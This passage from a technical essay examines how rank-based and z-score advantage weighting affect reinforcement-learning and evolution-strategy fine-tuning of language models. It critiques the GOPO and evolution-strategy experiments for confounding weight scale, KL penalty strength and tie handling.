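Their theorem splits the gradient into its expected value given the advantages and a random remainder. If the remainders from different responses are uncorrelated and equally large on average, the expected squared length of the total remainder is proportional to the average squared advantage. At $G=8$, the average squared advantage is 1.71 times its value under GRPO, so the total remainder is $\sqrt{1.71}\approx1.31$ times as long.

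This result depends entirely on the choice of 2 and −2 as the end points. If the weights ran from 1.53 to −1.53, the average squared advantage for eight responses would be 1, the same as for z-scores. If they ran from 1 to −1, it would be 0.43, and the same theorem would show that ranking makes gradients smaller. For two responses, the z-scores are 1 and −1 and the rank weights are 2 and −2, so GOPO is GRPO with doubled advantages. The theorem compares two scales and doesn't show whether order is a better signal than score.

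The larger scale does have one lasting effect. Let $g$ be the gradient from rank weights with an average square of 1. At $G=8$, GOPO follows

$$1.31\,g-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=1.31\Big(g-\frac{\beta}{1.31}\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The factor outside the bracket acts like a higher learning rate, which Adam mostly cancels. Inside the bracket, the KL penalty is 24% weaker. Choi and colleagues observe that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster than GRPO, and they attribute this to GOPO's larger gradients. A weaker penalty would contribute to the same result with any kind of weights. Testing the effect of ranking alone in groups of eight would require scaling the rank weights to run from 1.53 to −1.53, or raising $\beta$ by 31%.

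## What happened when ranks and z-scores were tried on language models

Choi and colleagues ran neither of those tests. They trained the same models with GOPO and with GRPO and compared them after equal numbers of steps. GOPO did modestly better in most comparisons, but this design doesn't isolate how much of the difference comes from ranking. The other evidence comes from evolution strategies for language models, where most developers chose z-scores despite the old advice to use ranks.

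### The GOPO experiments

The experiments started from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The tasks were summarising forum posts (the TL;DR dataset), chat (UltraChat), and following instructions (trained on Tulu-3 and tested on the IFEval benchmark). Skywork, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, scored the responses in most runs. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on chat, the reward model was QRM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

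To compare the trained models, Choi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a prompt and one response from each model, in random order. GPT-5 picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won most of them won the comparison. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GOPO's response won. The table summarises 168 win rates, measured at eight or ten checkpoints per run and at three sampling temperatures, which control how varied the responses are.

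| Model and task | Average | Range | Below 0.50 | Average at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0 of 30 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 8 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 4B, summaries | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.60 | 5 of 30 | 0.51 |
| 4B, chat | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 4 of 30 | 0.54 |
| 8B, summaries | 0.57 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0 of 24 | 0.56 |
| 8B, chat | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.59 | 5 of 24 | 0.57 |

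The overall average win rate is 0.54. GOPO did best on summaries and worst in the only setting with QRM, so there is little evidence that the benefit extends beyond Skywork. Choi and colleagues write that GOPO is "guaranteed" to tie or win wherever training stops, but that claim is too strong because 22 win rates are below 0.50. Their confidence intervals come from sampling responses several times, so they don't reflect differences between training runs.

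If ranking only made training faster, GOPO's lead should shrink as GRPO catches up. The lead shrank with the 4B model on summaries, where GOPO's average win rate fell from 0.56 over the first four checkpoints to 0.50 over the last three. But with the 8B model on chat, its average win rate rose from 0.50 over the first two checkpoints to 0.57 over the last two.

IFEval uses a program, rather than a model's judgment, to test whether each response obeys constraints such as a length limit or a ban on commas. With the 1.7B model, GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's at every temperature and came earlier in training. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the scores of both methods, but there is no obvious reason it would favour GOPO.

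### Half the steps, but further from the reference

Choi and colleagues also claim that GOPO trains about twice as fast. They measured when GOPO's average reward-model score on held-out prompts matched GRPO's best. For summaries, this happened at step 250 of 500 with the 1.7B model, step 125 of roughly 250 with the 4B model, and step 100 of 200 with the 8B model. For chat, it happened at step 175 of roughly 250 with the 4B model and step 125 of 200 with the 8B model. GPT-5 rated these early GOPO models about equal to the fully trained GRPO models, with win rates of 0.50 to 0.53.

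The saving is therefore between 30% and 50%. A saving in steps can look large even when the difference in reward is small, because once GRPO's curve flattens, a slightly higher curve reaches GRPO's final level much earlier.

The more serious problem is that GOPO moves away from the reference policy faster, so at equal steps the two methods have not diverged from it equally. A policy that has moved further has usually had more opportunity to gain reward. Choi and colleagues do set a limit on KL divergence. They measured the divergence of the 1.7B model after 500 steps and stopped training the larger models once GOPO had reached the same value. But this rule depends only on GOPO's divergence, and GRPO was still below the limit at that step.

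A fairer comparison would use checkpoints with equal divergence. The appendices show how the divergence grew on the summary task, but they don't compare rewards or win rates at equal divergence. They also don't include a run in which the rank weights have the same average squared value as z-scores.

The larger scale of GOPO's weights probably doesn't explain the whole saving. In groups of eight, the weights are about 1.31 times as large as z-scores. If every step were 1.31 times as long, the same distance would take 76% as many steps, and an optimiser like Adam would cancel most of that difference. The relatively weaker KL penalty could account for some of the rest. Using the order may well bring a real benefit, but the experiments don't measure how large it is.

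GOPO's experiments also compare ranks only with z-scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* improved on z-scores too, but by not dividing by the standard deviation, which gives near-ties less weight instead of the full weight they get from ranking. Two opposite treatments of near-ties have therefore beaten the same baseline, and GOPO's results don't show which is better or how ranks compare with clipped scores or distances from the median.

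The quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues and the pairwise comparisons in *Pref-GRPO* don't settle this either, because both methods change more than the weights.

Choi and colleagues seem to have arrived at ranks independently of evolution strategies. They base their argument for ranks on how reward models learn, and their reference list includes no paper on CMA-ES or natural evolution strategies. The closest work they cite is the 2014 preference-based method that used CMA-ES to choose doses in a simulated cancer treatment, which they present as an example of learning from preferences. Evolution strategies are a precedent for GOPO because the two updates have the same structure.

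### What evolution strategies for language models use

Salimans and colleagues ranked the returns of their perturbed networks, but most later work that applies evolution strategies to language models does not rank returns.

| Work | Score of each perturbed model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | task reward | z-scores |
| Hoy and colleagues | task reward | z-scores |
| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* | task reward | z-scores, compared with raw rewards |
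| *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* | accuracy on a set of questions | score minus question mean, divided by one standard deviation for the batch |
| *EA4LLM* | log-probability of the correct next token | z-scores, with ranks as an option |

Qiu and colleagues chose z-scores to keep the scale of the reward the same across iterations and tasks. They didn't test ranks, but thought ranks could improve the results, as could other standard additions they left out, such as mirrored sampling and the Adam optimiser.

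With z-scores, the evolution strategy nonetheless worked without separate tuning for each model, a convenience people usually claim for ranks. On Countdown, a task that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, it used one set of hyperparameters for seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement-learning baselines were tuned separately for each model, but the evolution strategy was more accurate on all seven. For Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 60.5%, while the best baseline reached 32.5%.

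*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduced a method called EGGROLL, which perturbs each weight matrix by a product of two thin matrices. This is cheap enough for every response in a large batch to come from a differently perturbed model. For fine-tuning, its score for perturbed model $i$ on $m$ questions is

$$\bar s_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{s_{ij}-\mu_j}{\bar\sigma},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the model's score on question $j$, $\mu_j$ is the average score of all the perturbed models on that question, and $\bar\sigma$ is one standard deviation for the whole batch. If every model answers every question, this simplifies to the model's average accuracy minus the population's average accuracy, divided by $\bar\sigma$.

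EGGROLL uses a single $\bar\sigma$ to give every question the same weight, so it avoids the extra weight that GRPO's division gives to very easy and very hard questions.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware and in the same time. EGGROLL's lead can't be credited to how it weights scores, because it also ran 1,024 responses in parallel per GPU, while GRPO ran only 64.

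Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out which update EGGROLL follows on average, but their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Within a single update, this division changes only the length of the step. Over many updates, it can also change the average direction, because populations whose scores are close together get more weight.

The standard implementation of EGGROLL evaluates each perturbation twice, once added to the parameters and once subtracted, and uses the difference between the two scores. Kaya and Hashemi instead evaluate each perturbation once and subtract the average score of the other models:

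$$F_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}F_j=\frac{N}{N-1}\,(F_i-\bar F).$$

The factor $N/(N-1)$ exactly cancels the shrinkage caused by subtracting the full-sample mean. The new method has the same expected update as EGGROLL but needs half as many evaluations per perturbation. This better use of evaluations, without any ranking, improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 percentage points for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters in equal training time. Of the 14 settings tested, 11 showed a statistically significant gain and none a significant loss. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also found no benefit from evaluating each perturbation in both directions.

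### Ranks as an untested option

*EA4LLM* trains language models on ordinary text. Its introduction lists rank shaping among the features that make this practical, but its baseline configuration has it switched off. Its ablations vary the number of text samples (from 1,000 to 7,000) and the population size (from 20 to 40), but don't compare ranks with z-scores.

That comparison would need to control for the scale of the weights. The rank weights in *EA4LLM* run from 1 to −1, so their average square is $\frac{N+1}{3(N-1)}$, which is 0.36 for the usual population of 30. For z-scores it is 1. At the same learning rate, switching from z-scores to ranks would therefore shrink the weights by 40%. In GOPO, the rank weights are instead larger than z-scores. A difference in either comparison could be due to scale alone.

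In experiments on standard test functions, *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* used a grid search to choose between raw scores and ranks for each method and problem, but the results don't show how much the choice mattered.

Its language-model experiment searched for the best way to merge a 7-billion-parameter model with three fine-tuned versions of itself. The optimisers it compared use weights that grow exponentially with fitness, so the experiment provides no evidence about ranks. In a simulated robot experiment in the same paper, one of these optimisers worked when the exponent was fitness divided by its standard deviation in the current population, but produced no useful policies when the exponent was fitness times a fixed multiplier. This agrees with the theoretical result that much of the benefit of rank weights comes from removing the effect of the scores' spread.

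### How the size of the weights affects drift

Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks, using z-scores and a population of 30 as Qiu and colleagues had. In separate runs for each task, 300 steps of the evolution strategy gave slightly higher accuracy than GRPO on every task (78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown, for example). But when they trained one model on the tasks in sequence, with 100 steps per task, the evolution strategy moved the parameters about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did.

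They explain this as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have little effect on the task. Along such a direction, the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is unrelated to the weight $w_i$, so the update is random. For an update of $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$, its variance per parameter is $\frac{\alpha^2}{N}$ times the average of $w_i^2$. Over $T$ steps and $d$ parameters, the expected squared distance is

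$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}\times\text{average of } w_i^2 .$$

With z-scores, the last factor is always 1. Setting $\alpha=0.00075$, $d=4$ billion and $N=30$ gives the predictions below, which match the measured distances closely.

| Steps | Predicted distance | Measured distance, evolution strategy | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 87 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 122 | 123 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 150 | 150 | 1.7 |
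| 400 | 173 | 173 | 1.8 |

How far a model's parameters move doesn't directly determine how much its behaviour changes. After training on Countdown, the model's answers on that task had changed less under the evolution strategy (a KL divergence of 0.21) than under GRPO (0.38), but its answers on other tasks had changed more. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 percentage points under the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 under GRPO.

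Rank weights with an average square of 1 would produce the same random drift as z-scores, because the formula depends only on the size of the weights. The drift distance would be 40% shorter with the scale in *EA4LLM* and about 19% longer with GOPO's scale. With raw scores, by contrast, the random part of the update shrinks as the perturbed models' scores become more alike, if the method subtracts the mean.

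### A population of two

Cho and Han (2026) argue in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the normalisation may partly explain why evolution strategies seemed to need a larger population with some rewards than with others. Earlier work had fine-tuned language models with a single perturbation, evaluated in both directions, when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, evolution strategies had seemed to need a population of about 30.

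They used two perturbations per step. For each perturbation $\varepsilon_i$, they compared the model's accuracy with $\varepsilon_i$ added and with it subtracted, on the same 16 questions. The difference $A_i$ is the weight for that pair. One version used the raw differences, and the other converted them to z-scores. They ran both versions for 200 steps on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K and TREC, a question-classification task.

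With z-scores, accuracy fell towards zero for every model on both tasks, sometimes after a brief rise. With raw differences, accuracy improved in five of the six settings, reaching about 55% for the 1.5B model on GSM8K. It stayed level in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K.

An obvious suspect is ties. If both members of each pair answer equally many questions correctly, the step contains no information. Each question adds 1 to the difference in correct answers if only the first model gets it right, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between the two models' correctness, and $B$ the number of questions. The total then has variance $2Bp(1-p)(1-\rho)$, and a normal approximation gives

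$$P(\text{tie})\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}} .$$

Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, this formula was off by 0.02 on average. For the 1.5B model with 16 questions, the measured probability of a tie was 0.19. Both pairs therefore tie about 3.6% of the time, which is too rare to explain the collapse.

Cho and Han blame the z-scores. As in a GRPO group of two, the z-scores of two unequal differences are always 1 and −1, because the standard deviation and each difference's distance from the mean both equal half the gap between the two. (Software that divides by $N-1$ when computing the variance gives 0.71 and −0.71.) Ranks are the same as these z-scores except for scale, so ranking the two differences would have failed in the same way at a matched scale.

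Both methods can reverse a useful signal. Suppose the two models in the first pair answer 9 and 8 of the 16 questions correctly, and those in the second pair answer 10 and 6, so adding the noise helped in both cases.

| Weights | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| raw difference in accuracy | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| z-scores of the differences | −1 | 1 |
| linear ranks of the differences | −0.5 | 0.5 |
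| linear ranks of all four scores, then differences | 0.33 | 1 |

Converting the differences to z-scores or ranks moves the parameters away from the first perturbation, even though adding that perturbation improved accuracy. This happens because both conversions subtract the average difference, while the raw differences still include it. Ranking all four scores together before taking differences keeps the signs of both differences correct.

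The experiment therefore changes two things at once, subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread, and it also changes the size of the steps. By the variance formula, the raw differences for the 1.5B model have a standard deviation of about 0.13 at the start of training. Z-scores make the weights five to seven times as large, depending on how the software computes the standard deviation, but Cho and Han kept the learning rate the same. Large steps are even riskier with a small population, because by the random-walk formula, cutting the population from 30 to 2 makes the drift almost four times as large.

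Cho and Han argue that raw differences shrink when the signal is weak, so the steps get smaller at the right time, whereas z-scores always give a full-size step. The argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of smaller steps in general. A lower learning rate might also have prevented the collapse.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found the opposite: z-scores gave consistently higher training rewards than no normalisation. It used larger populations, of up to 64 perturbed models, although for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, a population of 16 ended within 0.01 of the reward that 64 reached. With more samples, z-scores preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and the estimate of the standard deviation is less noisy. Step size could also explain both findings. If the runs with and without z-scores used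 the same learning rate, raw rewards may have made the steps too small in the larger populations, and z-scores may have made them too large in the population of two.

Cho and Han propose dividing by the standard deviation only when it exceeds a chosen minimum $\varepsilon_0$, and by $\varepsilon_0$ otherwise:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{A_i-\bar A}{\max(s_A,\varepsilon_0)} .$$

Under this rule, the weights shrink when the differences are nearly equal. They didn't test it. In a population of two, the rule would still subtract the mean, so it could give a helpful perturbation a negative weight.

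### What tied rewards do to ranks

Binary rewards create a further problem for ranks because they produce many ties. GOPO's formula ranks the eight responses in a group from 1 to 8 and has no rule for ties. This hardly matters in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, since reward-model scores rarely tie. With right-or-wrong rewards, an ordinary sorting routine would order tied responses arbitrarily, so they would get different weights.

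The table shows how much of the sum of squared weights in a group of eight would reflect that arbitrary order.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Arbitrary share of squared weights |
|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 100% |
| 1 or 7 | 67% |
| 2 or 6 | 43% |
| 4 | 24% |

If all eight responses are wrong, the policy still gets a full-size update in a meaningless direction, with advantages from 2 to −2. Averaging the weights of tied responses, as Ollivier and colleagues do, reduces this update to zero, but linear ranks then do no more than subtracting the mean.

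Evolution strategies that score each perturbed model by its accuracy on a batch have the same problem to a lesser degree. Accuracy on 16 questions can take only 17 values, so a population of 30 must contain ties.

Averaging ties isn't enough for a population of two if the method ranks the pair differences. With a tie probability of 0.19, exactly one of the two pairs ties in about 31% of steps. The tied pair doesn't show which direction is better, but its difference of zero still ranks first or second and gets a full-size weight. Ranking all four scores together and averaging ties gives that pair a weight of zero, because its two members share a rank. The other pair's weight still doesn't depend on the size of its score difference. If the tied pair scores 8 and 8, the other pair gets the same weight whether its models score 9 and 7 or 13 and 3.
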